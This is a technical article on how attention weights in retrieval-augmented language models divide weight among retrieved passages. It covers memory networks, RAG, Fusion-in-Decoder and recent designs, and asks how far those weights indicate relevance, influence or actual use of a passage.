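# Attention over Retrieved Knowledge: What the Weights Do and What They Show

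## How attention divides weight among retrieved candidates

Attention is an operation in a neural network that gives each of several inputs a share of a fixed total, then adds the inputs together in proportion to their shares. Language models run it hundreds of times for every word they write. Many models also use a search system, which fetches passages that may bear on a question, and the model reads these with the question before it answers. Some of the passages are usually irrelevant, and some may be wrong. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print the shares, but researchers disagree about whether they show which passage the model used, partly because "used" can mean several things.

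In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) trained a search system to imitate a question-answering model's attention, assuming that the more attention a passage's words receive, the more relevant the passage is. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses seven features of a model's attention over retrieved documents, including the largest share and the gap between the two largest. It also cites earlier work that treats attention as a proxy for relevance and faithfulness.

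### Retrieval first, attention second

Retrieval picks a few items, called candidates, from a large store. A candidate can be a passage, a single fact or a path through a graph of facts. Attention then weighs the candidates against one another inside the model, so a passage that the retriever misses gets no weight, however good it is.

Retrieval and attention are usually combined in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and, during training, passed the best five or ten for each question to a text generator. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) calls RAG the default design where the needed information is sparse in a large corpus, and adds that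 attention also selects information to suit a query. The retriever selects passages by its own matching scores before the generator reads anything, and those scores can rank the same passages differently from the generator's attention.

A RAG system can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from its trained parameters without any retrieved text. On one benchmark, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Attention divides its total weight only among the items in the input, so parametric knowledge gets no share, and the weights add up to the same total whether the answer came from a passage or from the parameters.

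### From scores to weights

Learned attention began in machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one vector, and quality dropped on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each output word. A small network scored every source position against the translator's current state, and the scores determined the weights. They trained this network together with the rest of the translator, without anyone marking which words corresponded. In the same paper, they plotted the weights as a grid and interpreted them as showing which source positions "were considered more important".

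The form in general use now comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The model computes a query vector $q$ for the position it is working on, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for each item it can attend to. Then

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

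The attention score $s_i$ measures how well the query matches an item's key. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_i$, which are positive and sum to one. The output $z$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The model applies a further linear transformation to $z$ and adds the result to its internal state. An item's key therefore determines how much its value vector contributes to the output.

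Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of $q$ and $k_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of $q$ and $k_i$ has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 entries, which gives a standard deviation of 8. When two scores differ by 8, their weights differ by a factor of about 3,000. Without the divisor, nearly all the weight would go to one item, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting tiny gradients would stall training.

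A transformer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The original model had eight heads per attention layer, in stacks of six layers. Later layers attend to vectors that earlier layers have mixed. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, as when retrieved passages are in the prompt with the question. In cross-attention, the queries come from the text the model is writing, and the keys and values come from an input it encoded separately.

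A transformer computes a separate attention weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of a passage, in each head of each layer, for each token of the answer. It doesn't compute a single weight for the whole passage, so researchers have to pool the token-level values. Izacard and Grave averaged the scores, before the softmax, over every token of a passage and every layer and head. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, summed the weights on the evidence tokens and averaged over only the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt. These two methods may rank the same passages differently.

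### Three candidates and a copy

To keep the softmax simple, this example uses one head and treats each candidate as a single item. The question is when a bridge opened. Candidate A gives 1932 as the opening year, B records that construction began in 1928, and C is a local bus timetable. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores to get 7.389, 2.718 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.107, to get weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

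The table repeats the calculation, changing one thing at a time. The temperature in the last two rows is a number that divides every score before the softmax.

| Change | A | B | C | Added candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | none |
| A second copy of A | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| 100 more candidates, each scoring −5 | 0.627 | 0.231 | 0.085 | 0.057 in total |
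| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | none |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | none |

Look at B in the second row. Its text is the same, its score is the same, and it bears on the question exactly as it did before, yet it has lost 40% of its weight because a duplicate of something else arrived. What survives is the ratio between candidates: each copy of A still has $e \approx 2.72$ times the weight of B, since the ratio depends only on the gap between their scores. So it makes some sense to compare two candidates within one head and one prompt, and much less to compare one candidate's weight across two prompts. (In a real transformer the two copies would not score quite the same, because position and preceding text both enter into the vectors. The arithmetic is an idealisation.)

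The third row shows that numbers alone do little. A hundred poor matches take less from A than one equal match does.

The weights also don't show how good the best match is. If all three scores drop by 10, to −8, −9 and −10, the softmax still returns 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A passage with a weight of 0.665 can therefore be excellent or just the least bad of three useless ones. Because an exponential is never zero, even the bus timetable always gets some weight. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that a model cannot lower all its weights at once, even where no token warrants strong attention. Trained models often get around this by putting the surplus weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives much attention regardless of its content.

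Some designs relax the rule. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), each head subtracts a learned amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero. The amount starts at the equal share, which is one third with three candidates. At that value, A would keep 0.332, and B and C would get nothing. Another option is to add a learned constant to the denominator, which absorbs weight but has no value vector. If the constant adds 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 leave the three candidates with 0.917 of the total, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 leave them with about 0.0005, so the weights again reflect the absolute quality of the match. Linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, drops the normalisation altogether. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) notes that contributions then accumulate without competing for a fixed total.

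Temperature changes the weights without changing the scores. High temperatures push the weights towards equal shares, as *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) illustrates, and very low ones concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring candidate. The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is in effect a fixed temperature. Candidate A can therefore have a weight of 0.506 or 0.867 with the same scores, so a large weight may reflect a sharp head as much as a good match. Sharpening a head also does not make it more accurate. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the wrong item has the highest score, a temperature of zero gives it all the weight.

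### Competition in trained models

How much of this arithmetic shows up in practice? Veličković and colleagues proved that some of it must. If the highest and lowest of $n$ scores differ by at most $\delta$, then at temperature $\theta$ every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta},$$

so with $\delta$ bounded, every weight shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/n$ as items arrive. They measured $\delta$ in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on an input of about 4,000 tokens, and found an average of 5.69 across heads. At temperature 1 a head with that spread can put at most 7.4% of its weight on any one token. The widest spread was 14.78, for which the bound is far above one and rules nothing out, so some heads can stay sharp at that length.

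In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) saw the effect in a small language model they trained to read an entire collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. With 500 documents in the prompt, the right one supplied 0.91 of the attention output of a late layer. With 10,000 documents, it supplied 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so material from the wrong documents had replaced material from the right one. The right document's own score also fell as the collection grew, so competition from other documents was not the only cause.

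One of their remedies, taken from earlier work, multiplies every score by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is a tuned constant. This amounts to lowering the temperature as the collection grows. If the right document's original score exceeds each of the others by $\Delta$, its weight is roughly $1/(1+N^{1-s\Delta})$, which does not approach zero as $N$ grows if $s\Delta$ exceeds 1. At 10,000 documents, the rescaling raised the right document's share of attention from 0.18% to 1.9%. Although that share was still small, the model named the right document for roughly 17% of queries, up from 0.2%.

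How much added text reduces accuracy depends heavily on its content. Liu hid one sentence of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821" in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With neutral filler such as random words, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was at least 96% accurate. When sentences in the same format replaced the filler, some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to 11 to 21%. Across the five models tested, the true sentence received 0.51 to 0.77 of the selected heads' attention in the short prompts, and competing text cut that share to 0.17 to 0.31. The logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the models' loss, compared with 2 to 8% for the logarithm of prompt length.

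This is about the strongest evidence on record for using attention as an indicator, but it is only a correlation, because Liu never altered the attention to see whether the answer changed with it. In prompts without a contradicting sentence, the losses were small, and attention explained only 2 to 10% of them.

Ordinary prose competes somewhat with a relevant fact for attention. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background around it. Averaged over four models and all their heads, attention on the fact fell to 0.435 of its starting value. Each background token became less likely to outrank the fact (in one model the chance dropped from 0.475 to 0.224), but there were about 110 times as many background tokens.

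Duplicates look less harmful than the arithmetic might suggest. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, added a second copy of a retrieved passage to 200 prompts. Accuracy stayed at 58.5%, although the passages that the model reported using shifted a little. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, ran a similar test using invented facts that no model could already know. Exact copies of a supporting passage brought no significant gain, while supporting documents of different genres improved correctness by 17 to 47%. They also describe earlier work in which repetition did sway models when sources contradicted each other. Neither experiment recorded attention weights, so they show only that accuracy can stay roughly the same under a change that would shift the weights in the example substantially.

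### What a weight might be evidence of

People who draw a conclusion from the fact that a model "attended to" a passage may mean any of five properties. One property can be present without the others, so evidence that attention weights track one does not show that they track another.

A candidate is relevant if, judging from the texts alone, it bears on the question. Candidates A and B are relevant to the question of when the bridge opened, but the timetable is not.

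Support means that a candidate backs the answer given. This too can be judged from the texts alone, without looking inside the model. If the model answers "1932", A supports the answer and B does not. A passage can support an answer that the model reached without using it.

A candidate's contribution is what it adds to the model's internal state. For one head, this is the candidate's weight times its value vector, $\alpha_i v_i$. *Warranted Attention* (2026) uses this definition and warns that a high weight does not imply a useful contribution, because usefulness also depends on the direction of the value vector, the other items and everything the model computes afterwards.

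A candidate's influence is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters it. When Jain and Vedam deleted one passage from each prompt, usually one that the model had reported using, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5%.

A candidate is used if its content helps determine the answer. Influence is the usual test of use, but it is imperfect. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions with at least two supporting passages in the prompt and deleted the passages singly and then together. In 13.7% of cases, neither deletion alone did any harm, but deleting both did. Testing one passage at a time would have marked both as unused, although the model clearly needed something from the pair. The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a deletion changes more than the deleted text. When A is removed from the example, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining candidates, and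 B's weight rises from 0.245 to 0.731. If the answer then changes from 1932 to 1928, the change is due partly to the loss of A and partly to the increase in B's weight.

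## Model designs that weigh retrieved knowledge

The bridge example gave each candidate a single weight. Some of the first neural models that read stored facts did almost the same, so their designers could print one number beside each fact. Current language models have thousands of weights for every passage. Designs also differ in where the weights come from and whether the model can reject every candidate.

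### Memory networks

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that answers questions about short invented stories, such as "Where is the milk?" The candidates are the sentences of the story, up to the latest 50. Learned matrices turn the question into a vector $u$, and each sentence into one vector $m_i$ for matching and another, $c_i$, for output. The model applies the attention formula without the divisor, using $u$ as the query, $m_i$ as the keys and $c_i$ as the value vectors. It adds the result, $o$, to the question vector to get $u' = u + o$. It then reads the same sentences again with $u'$ as the query, so the result of the first read affects the weights in the second. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call each read a hop. After the last hop, the model predicts the answer from the updated vector.

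An earlier memory network picked a single sentence at each step and needed training data that marked the supporting sentences. The softmax allowed training on questions and answers alone. With 1,000 training questions for each of 20 tasks, the average error fell from 25.8% with one hop to 13.3% with three. On questions that need two supporting sentences, it fell from 62.0% to 14.0%. The earlier network, trained with marked sentences, still had a lower average error of 6.7%.

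For the milk question, the three sentences that received any weight were these:

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John dropped the milk. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| John took the milk there. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| John moved to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Even in this small model, a sentence has a definite weight only at a given hop. When the model correctly answered "hallway", the hallway sentence had a weight of zero at the first two hops and one at the third. Its average over the three hops is 0.33, well below the 0.63 average for the sentence about taking the milk, which does not mention the hallway.

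Sukhbaatar and colleagues derived both vectors from the same sentence. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, let the key and the value come from different texts, because the words that match a question often differ from the words that answer it. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key is the film and the relation, and the value is the director. They also stored each fact in reverse, for questions about what Scott directed. A word index first selects the keys that share a reasonably rare word with the question. The model scores these keys against the question, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and computes the weighted sum of the values. It then updates the query and reads again.

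On about 10,000 test questions about films, this model answered 93.9% correctly using a database of facts, compared with 78.5% for a memory network without separate keys and values. With Wikipedia text instead of the database, the scores were 76.2% and 69.9%.

For Wikipedia, the best version used a window of seven words around a name as the key, and either that name or the article's title as the value. A high weight means that the window matched the question, but the model receives only the name or the title. A sentence with several names produces several windows, each stored once with the name and once with the title, so the weight of the whole sentence is the sum of the weights of all these entries.

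In both kinds of memory network, the weights sum to one at every hop, so the network can't give every candidate zero weight. But a right answer doesn't have to come from the memory. In the same film test, a simple model that mapped questions straight to answers, with no facts as input, got 54.4% right.

### An entry for "none of these"

Yang and Mitchell (2019), in *Leveraging Knowledge Bases in LSTMs for Improving Machine Reading*, first presented in 2017, let their model ignore the knowledge it retrieves. The model reads a sentence word by word and labels names and events. At each word, it looks up candidate concepts in WordNet, a hand-built database of word senses, and NELL, a collection of facts that a program gathered from the web. These candidates can be misleading. In "Santiago is charged with murder", for example, Santiago is a person, but the knowledge base may list only the city.

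Their remedy, which they adapted from an image-captioning model, was to add one more entry to the softmax. This entry, the sentinel, has a vector $s$ that the model computes from the sentence it is reading. If the concepts have vectors $v_i$ and weights $\alpha_i$, and the sentinel has weight $\beta$, the model adds

$$m = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i + \beta s, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i + \beta = 1,$$

to its internal state. When $\beta$ is close to one, the concepts add almost nothing. Each concept has one weight for each word that the model reads.

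Suppose we add a sentinel with a score of 2 to the bridge example. A's weight drops from 0.665 to 0.399 and the sentinel gets 0.399, just as when we added a second copy of A. But the three candidates' combined weight is now 0.601, and that total can change. If their scores all drop by 10 while the sentinel's stays at 2, their combined weight falls below 0.0001. Without a sentinel, it would still be 1.

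The sentinel has a value vector, unlike a learned constant in the denominator, so when the model puts weight on the sentinel instead of the knowledge base, it adds more information from the sentence rather than adding nothing.

The sentinel's weight $\beta$ can be large because the concepts are wrong, as with Santiago, or because they are right but the sentence makes them unnecessary. Yang and Mitchell plotted the weights for the word "clinton" in two sentences, one about a place and one about a person. The sentinel had more weight in the first, and they explained that the word "in" before the name already pointed to a place. A low weight on a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is irrelevant.

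The full model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.0 on a standard test of entity labelling. A model that received the same concepts as plain yes-or-no features scored 86.9, and one with no knowledge base scored 86.0. Yang and Mitchell did not test their model without the sentinel, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the option to ignore retrieved concepts.

### The Knowledgeable Reader

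In *Knowledgeable Reader*, Mihaylov and Frank (2018) used a key-value memory to store commonsense facts. Their model reads 20 sentences of a children's story and fills in a missing word in the next one, choosing from ten options. They presented the weights as one advantage of the design because the weights let people trace the facts behind an answer.

The candidates are facts from ConceptNet, a crowd-sourced collection of statements such as "a bow is used for hunting animals". A retrieval step scores the subject and object of each fact, giving each 4 points for containing one of the ten options, 3 for a word from the question and 2 for a word from the story. The model usually receives 50 facts, shared equally among the options so that common words don't crowd out rare ones.

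Each fact's key comes from its subject and its value from its object. For every token of the story and the question, the model computes a separate softmax over the facts, and the weighted sum of the values gives a knowledge vector $c^{\text{kn}}$ for that token. It then mixes this with the token's ordinary vector $c$:

$$c' = \gamma c + (1-\gamma)\, c^{\text{kn}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5 .$$

Stories in the test set for common nouns average 461 tokens, so each fact has about 461 weights, and a question involves roughly 23,000.

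Because $\gamma$ is fixed, half of every mixed vector comes from the facts, however poor they are. The model also keeps the unmixed vectors. It matches the question to the story in four ways, with and without the facts mixed into each, and combines the results using learned multipliers. But those multipliers are the same for every question, so the model can't exclude the facts only for the questions where they don't help.

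With the facts, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.6% on missing common nouns, and from 70.3% to 71.4% on missing names. Using 500 facts instead of 50 changed common-noun accuracy by less than a point. Mihaylov and Frank suspected that more facts didn't help because training gave the model no signal about which ones to attend to. Zhang, Geng and colleagues later added such a signal to a different model that attends over ConceptNet facts, described in *Knowledge-Aware Procedural Text Understanding with Multi-Stage Training* (2021). A term in their training objective acts directly on the attention, so the weights partly reflect what the designers rewarded.

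In the main example from Mihaylov and Frank, someone bends down to a bird, brushes the feathers from "his xxxxx" and kisses his closed eyes, and the missing word is "head". Retrieval had not found the fact that eyes are part of a head, and the model gave the question's highest weight to the fact that an ear is part of a head. Adding the retrieved facts to the question raised the score for "head". Mihaylov and Frank think the model was searching for knowledge about eyes and selected a related fact.

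The weights fit that account, but the fact could also have helped mainly by supplying the word "head", one of the ten options. The value vector encodes the fact's object, with the subject and relation only as a starting point, so the vector that reached the question mostly represented "head". The retrieval step had also already favoured facts that contain an option. Another fact ending in "head" might have worked just as well. Comparing scores with and without the facts shows that the facts as a group made a difference here, but not that the one about ears did.

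### Document probabilities in the original RAG model

The original RAG model gives each document one number, but the number doesn't come from the generator's attention. Lewis and colleagues encode the question $x$ and each document $z$ as vectors, and a softmax over their dot products gives the retriever's probability $p(z \mid x)$. The generator then reads the question with one document at a time, and the model averages the resulting predictions. It can do so in two ways:

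$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_z p(z \mid x) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}),$$

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_i \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}).$$

The first bases the whole answer $y$ on a single document, while the second can draw on a different document for each token $y_i$.

Suppose the retriever's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the generator gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 after reading A, 0.1 after B and 0.2 after C. If the answer is one token long, the two formulas agree:

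$$0.665 \times 0.9 + 0.245 \times 0.1 + 0.090 \times 0.2 = 0.641 .$$

Document A contributes 0.5985 to the answer's probability, which is 93% of the total. Lewis and colleagues call such a share the document posterior. These shares divide the answer's probability exactly among the documents. Designs that mix value vectors inside the network have no such division, because every later step works on the mixture.

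The exact split can still mislead. Suppose the date was already stored in the generator's parameters, and the generator gave "1932" a probability of 0.9 whichever document it received. A's share would then equal the retriever's probability for A, 0.665, even though no document affected the answer. Lewis and colleagues saw signs of this when their model wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One document had a high posterior at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*, but the posterior flattened after the first token of each title. Given only "The Sun", the generator completed the title without retrieval.

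The generator also has attention weights, but it processes each document in a separate pass with its own softmax, so more attention to one document doesn't reduce attention to another. Neither formula includes a term for answering without a document. The model therefore always conditions on retrieved documents, although the generator may ignore their content.

### Thousands of weights per passage

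Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave introduced in 2020, applies one softmax across all the passages. An encoder reads each passage separately, together with the question, and turns every token into a vector. The model joins these vectors end to end, and the decoder uses cross-attention over all of them as it writes the answer. Encoding compute grows in proportion to the number of passages, because tokens in different passages never attend to one another in the encoder.

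Because of this separation, the encoder produces identical outputs for two copies of a passage, so the copies receive identical weights. The equal split between A and its copy in the earlier example is therefore exact for this design.

With 100 passages of 250 tokens and a decoder with 24 layers of 16 heads, each passage has 96,000 attention weights for every token of the answer. The design has no sentinel, but each encoded passage includes a copy of the question, so a head can put its weight on that copy.

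Most current systems paste the retrieved passages into the prompt. Each softmax then covers the passages along with the instructions, the question and the answer so far, so the passages' total weight is no longer fixed. A model can give them little weight by putting more elsewhere, for instance on an attention sink, although nobody designed the sink for that purpose.

Plain concatenation also makes it unclear which passage's content a weight applies to. In most current language models, each token can attend to all earlier tokens. If passage A comes before passage B in the prompt, the vectors at B's positions in later layers may already contain information from A. A large weight on B's tokens can then bring in some of A's content, and the weights don't show this.

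### Two designs from 2026

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, started from a problem with adding more passages. As the number grew, the chance that the right evidence was among them kept rising, but accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell. Their system keeps the passages out of the prompt. A separate encoder turns three chunks of 256 tokens into 768 vectors $C_j$, and a small added module gives each of them the weight

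$$w_j = \mu_j \, \sigma\!\left(W^\top [C_j ; h] + a\right).$$

Here $h$ is the language model's internal state at the latest token, and $W$ and $a$ are learned. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any score into a gate value between 0 and 1. The factor $\mu_j$ is a learned number for position $j$ that is the same for every question, so part of a token's weight depends on its position rather than its content. The module adds $\alpha \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(\sum_j w_j C_j)$ to the model's state, where $\alpha$ is also a learned number.

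These weights don't have to sum to one. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gates for A, B and C would be 0.881, 0.731 and 0.500, and adding a copy of A wouldn't change any of them. If all three scores dropped by 10, every gate would fall below 0.001.

LayerNorm largely prevents the gates from rejecting every token. It rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights by 0.001 leaves the result practically the same. The multiplier $\alpha$ can't compensate, because it doesn't vary with the question. The gates can therefore choose among tokens but can't shrink their total contribution. Rescaling also makes the tokens compete again, because a second copy of A would leave B with a smaller part of a vector whose size is fixed.

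The gates also seem to matter less than one would expect. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the average score over four benchmarks was 25.2. Removing the gates lowered it to 24.4 but improved the results on two of the benchmarks. Removing what Chen and colleagues call the token mask, apparently the position factors $\mu_j$, lowered it to 22.2. Weighting whole chunks instead of tokens gave 24.1, only about one point lower than the full model. Chen and colleagues also describe ReFilter's weights as more faithful than ordinary attention, based on one example in which the answer, "Iraq", consistently had high weights. The example doesn't establish how the model reached the answer, although the pattern is what a reader would expect.

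*Retrieval from Within* uses the answering model's own attention to retrieve chunks. In its encoder-decoder system, INTRA, the encoder processes all 759,000 chunks of a collection in advance. For each question, a standard word-matching method selects ten initial chunks, which the decoder reads along with the question and 64 learned retrieval tokens. INTRA takes the attention queries that the decoder computes at those tokens, combines them across layers and heads with learned weights, and compares them with every chunk in the collection. To score a chunk, it finds each query's best match within the chunk and adds up the match scores. The decoder then attends over the four highest-scoring chunks and one of the original ten in the usual way.

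Each chunk gets one retrieval score and then many ordinary attention weights. The retrieval scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, but INTRA always passes five chunks along, so it can't reject every chunk at the retrieval stage.

On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need two passages, INTRA ranked both passages in its top five for 70.1% of questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional retriever tested. On questions that usually need just one passage, INTRA had no clear lead.

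The INTRA team also tested whether a chunk's score reflects its influence on the answer. They gave the decoder 20 chunks for each HotpotQA question and removed them one at a time. Removing the top-ranked chunk lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 7.2 percentage points, while removing a chunk ranked sixth to tenth had no detectable effect. But when INTRA had retrieved both supporting chunks, the higher-scoring one was the more influential in 47.3% of cases, no better than chance.

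### Building one number from many

INTRA's score depends on how its designers chose to calculate it, and that choice affects the results. To save computation, the default version averages the tokens of each chunk into seven vectors before matching. In runs that varied this number, INTRA found both HotpotQA passages for 48.9% of questions with one vector per chunk, 59.9% with seven and 71.2% with no averaging.

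Anyone measuring how much attention a passage received faces the same choice. Suppose passage A has four tokens and passage B has ten. In one head, A's tokens receive 0.30, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, each of B's tokens receives 0.05, and the remaining 0.14 goes to the question.

| Method of pooling | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the token weights | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the token weights | 0.09 | 0.05 |
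| Largest token weight | 0.30 | 0.05 |

B ranks first by the sum, and A ranks first by the other two measures. Sums favour long passages, while means penalise a passage with one important word among many unimportant ones. Pooling over heads can reverse the order again. If seven other heads each give A a total of 0.10 and B a total of 0.05, the average of the sums over all eight heads is 0.13 for A and 0.11 for B, so A ranks first.

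Averaging the scores before the softmax, as Izacard and Grave did, gives yet another result. When the best score is 2, tokens with scores of −5 and −20 both have weights close to zero, but the −20 lowers its passage's average far more. The choice of which answer token to examine also matters, because the leading document can change partway through a sentence, as it did in the Hemingway clue.

A researcher who reports the weight of a fact in an early memory network only has to name the hop. In a current language model, a fact's weight is undefined until the researcher states which tokens, heads and layers went into the number, and how they were combined.

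## Weight as a sign of relevance and support

With sensible pooling, attention weights are a good guide to which text is relevant. Several groups have used them to train search systems, rank search results and add citations to answers, often matching or beating systems designed for these tasks. However, most of this evidence comes from comparing the weights with judgements about texts, and those judgements don't depend on how the model reached its answer.

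### Training a retriever to imitate attention

A retriever usually learns from questions paired with relevant passages, and labelling enough pairs by hand is expensive. A common shortcut is to count any passage that contains the answer as relevant. Izacard and Grave point out that a sentence about Ada Lovelace's death in London then counts as relevant to "where was Ada Lovelace born?", because it contains the answer, "London". They instead took their labels from the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved passages, which in their case was Fusion-in-Decoder.

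The label for a passage $p$ is its attention score at the first token of the answer, averaged over the passage's $T$ tokens and the decoder's $L$ layers of $H$ heads:

$$G_p = \frac{1}{TLH}\sum_{t,l,h} s_{t,l,h}.$$

The retriever encodes the question and the passage separately and computes its own score $S_p$ from the dot product of the two vectors. A softmax over the passages turns each set of scores into a distribution, $\tilde G$ and $\tilde S$. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

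$$\sum_p \tilde G_p \log\frac{\tilde G_p}{\tilde S_p},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The improved retriever fetches new passages, the reader trains on those, and the cycle repeats.

Before training this way, Izacard and Grave checked whether attention scores were good labels. With 100 passages per question, their reader gave exactly the right answer 48.2% of the time. With only the existing retriever's top 10, it scored 42.9%. With the 10 passages that had the highest attention scores, it scored 46.8%, recovering 3.9 of the 5.3 points lost. Attention had an advantage here, because the reader had to process all 100 passages together with the question to produce the scores. Discarding the other 90 passages lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so as a group they had little influence on it. This is some evidence about influence as well as relevance, but it doesn't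 show which of the remaining ten passages the reader used, if any.

Training on these labels improved retrieval considerably. Starting from passages that a word-matching method had found, two rounds raised the share of questions with the answer somewhere in the top 20 passages from 59.3% to 80.4%. Starting from a general-purpose text encoder that was nearly useless for search, three rounds raised it from 4.8% to 67.8%. This measure has the same flaw as the shortcut, since the sentence about Lovelace's death would count as a success if the expected answer were "London". The pooling rule made a modest difference. After one round, averaging over tokens gave 76.4%, and taking each passage's highest-scoring token gave 72.5%.

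Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, multiplied each attention weight by the length of its value vector before pooling. They found this a better measure of relevance than attention alone, according to Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023), in *Scaling Down, LiTting Up*. *Atlas* also describes three other training signals for the retriever. One of them, perplexity distillation, doesn't involve attention. It labels each document $d_k$ by how probable the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ becomes when the model reads that document:

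$$P(d_k) = \frac{p(a \mid q, d_k)}{\sum_i p(a \mid q, d_i)} .$$

This is the document posterior of the original RAG model with the retriever's probabilities set equal. With the generator's probabilities from the bridge example, the labels for A, B and C would be 0.75, 0.08 and 0.17. C, the bus timetable, would outrank B, the record of when construction began, because B makes the model more likely to give the wrong year. Attention ranked B above C. B is more relevant than C but less helpful, so a retriever would learn different things from attention weights and from these labels.

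The quality of attention labels also depends on how good the reader is. In *Unveiling the Magic*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024) trained retrievers on the attention of Falcon-1B, a small open language model, with five passages per question. When they tuned the reader to answer questions before training the retriever, the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages rose from 39.1% to 64.5%. When they trained both together, starting from the untuned reader, the share ended at 3.0%. On a second benchmark, the two approaches ended at 64.3% and 2.2%. Among the tokens closest in meaning to the answer, closer tokens tended to receive more attention in the successful run, with a rank correlation of 0.35. In the failed run, the correlation was 0.08. The failure was probably due in part to a feedback loop in which poor labels damaged the retriever, which then gave the reader worse passages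 to attend to. These results are for models of about a billion parameters. Later experiments showed that larger models can produce useful rankings without any tuning for the task.

Tamber and colleagues used attention to rank passages directly. They trained Fusion-in-Decoder readers to answer questions from 100 passages, without labels showing which passages were relevant, and then sorted the passages by attention weight times value length. They tested the rankings on the question-answering parts of BEIR, a set of search benchmarks whose relevance labels don't come from the reader. They measured nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Word matching scored 46.5, and re-ranking raised this to 52.4 with a model of 220 million parameters and 57.7 with one of 3 billion. Ignoring the tokens before the passage text, which include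 each passage's copy of the question, improved the rankings.

### Ranking with an ordinary language model

In-context re-ranking applies the same idea to off-the-shelf chat models (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024, *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*). The procedure starts with a list of documents from a conventional search.

1. Put the documents in a prompt with an instruction to answer the question or find relevant information, and put the query $Q$ at the end.
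2. Let the model read the prompt. For each document token $j$, add up the attention weights it receives from the query tokens in every layer and head, and divide by the number of query tokens:
$$a_j(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{k \in Q} \alpha^{l,h}_{k \to j} .$$
3. Replace the query with "N/A" and repeat. Subtract the second result from the first to get $c_j = a_j(Q) - a_j(\text{N/A})$.
4. Within each document, drop tokens whose $c_j$ is more than two standard deviations below the document's mean. Add up the rest to get the document's score.

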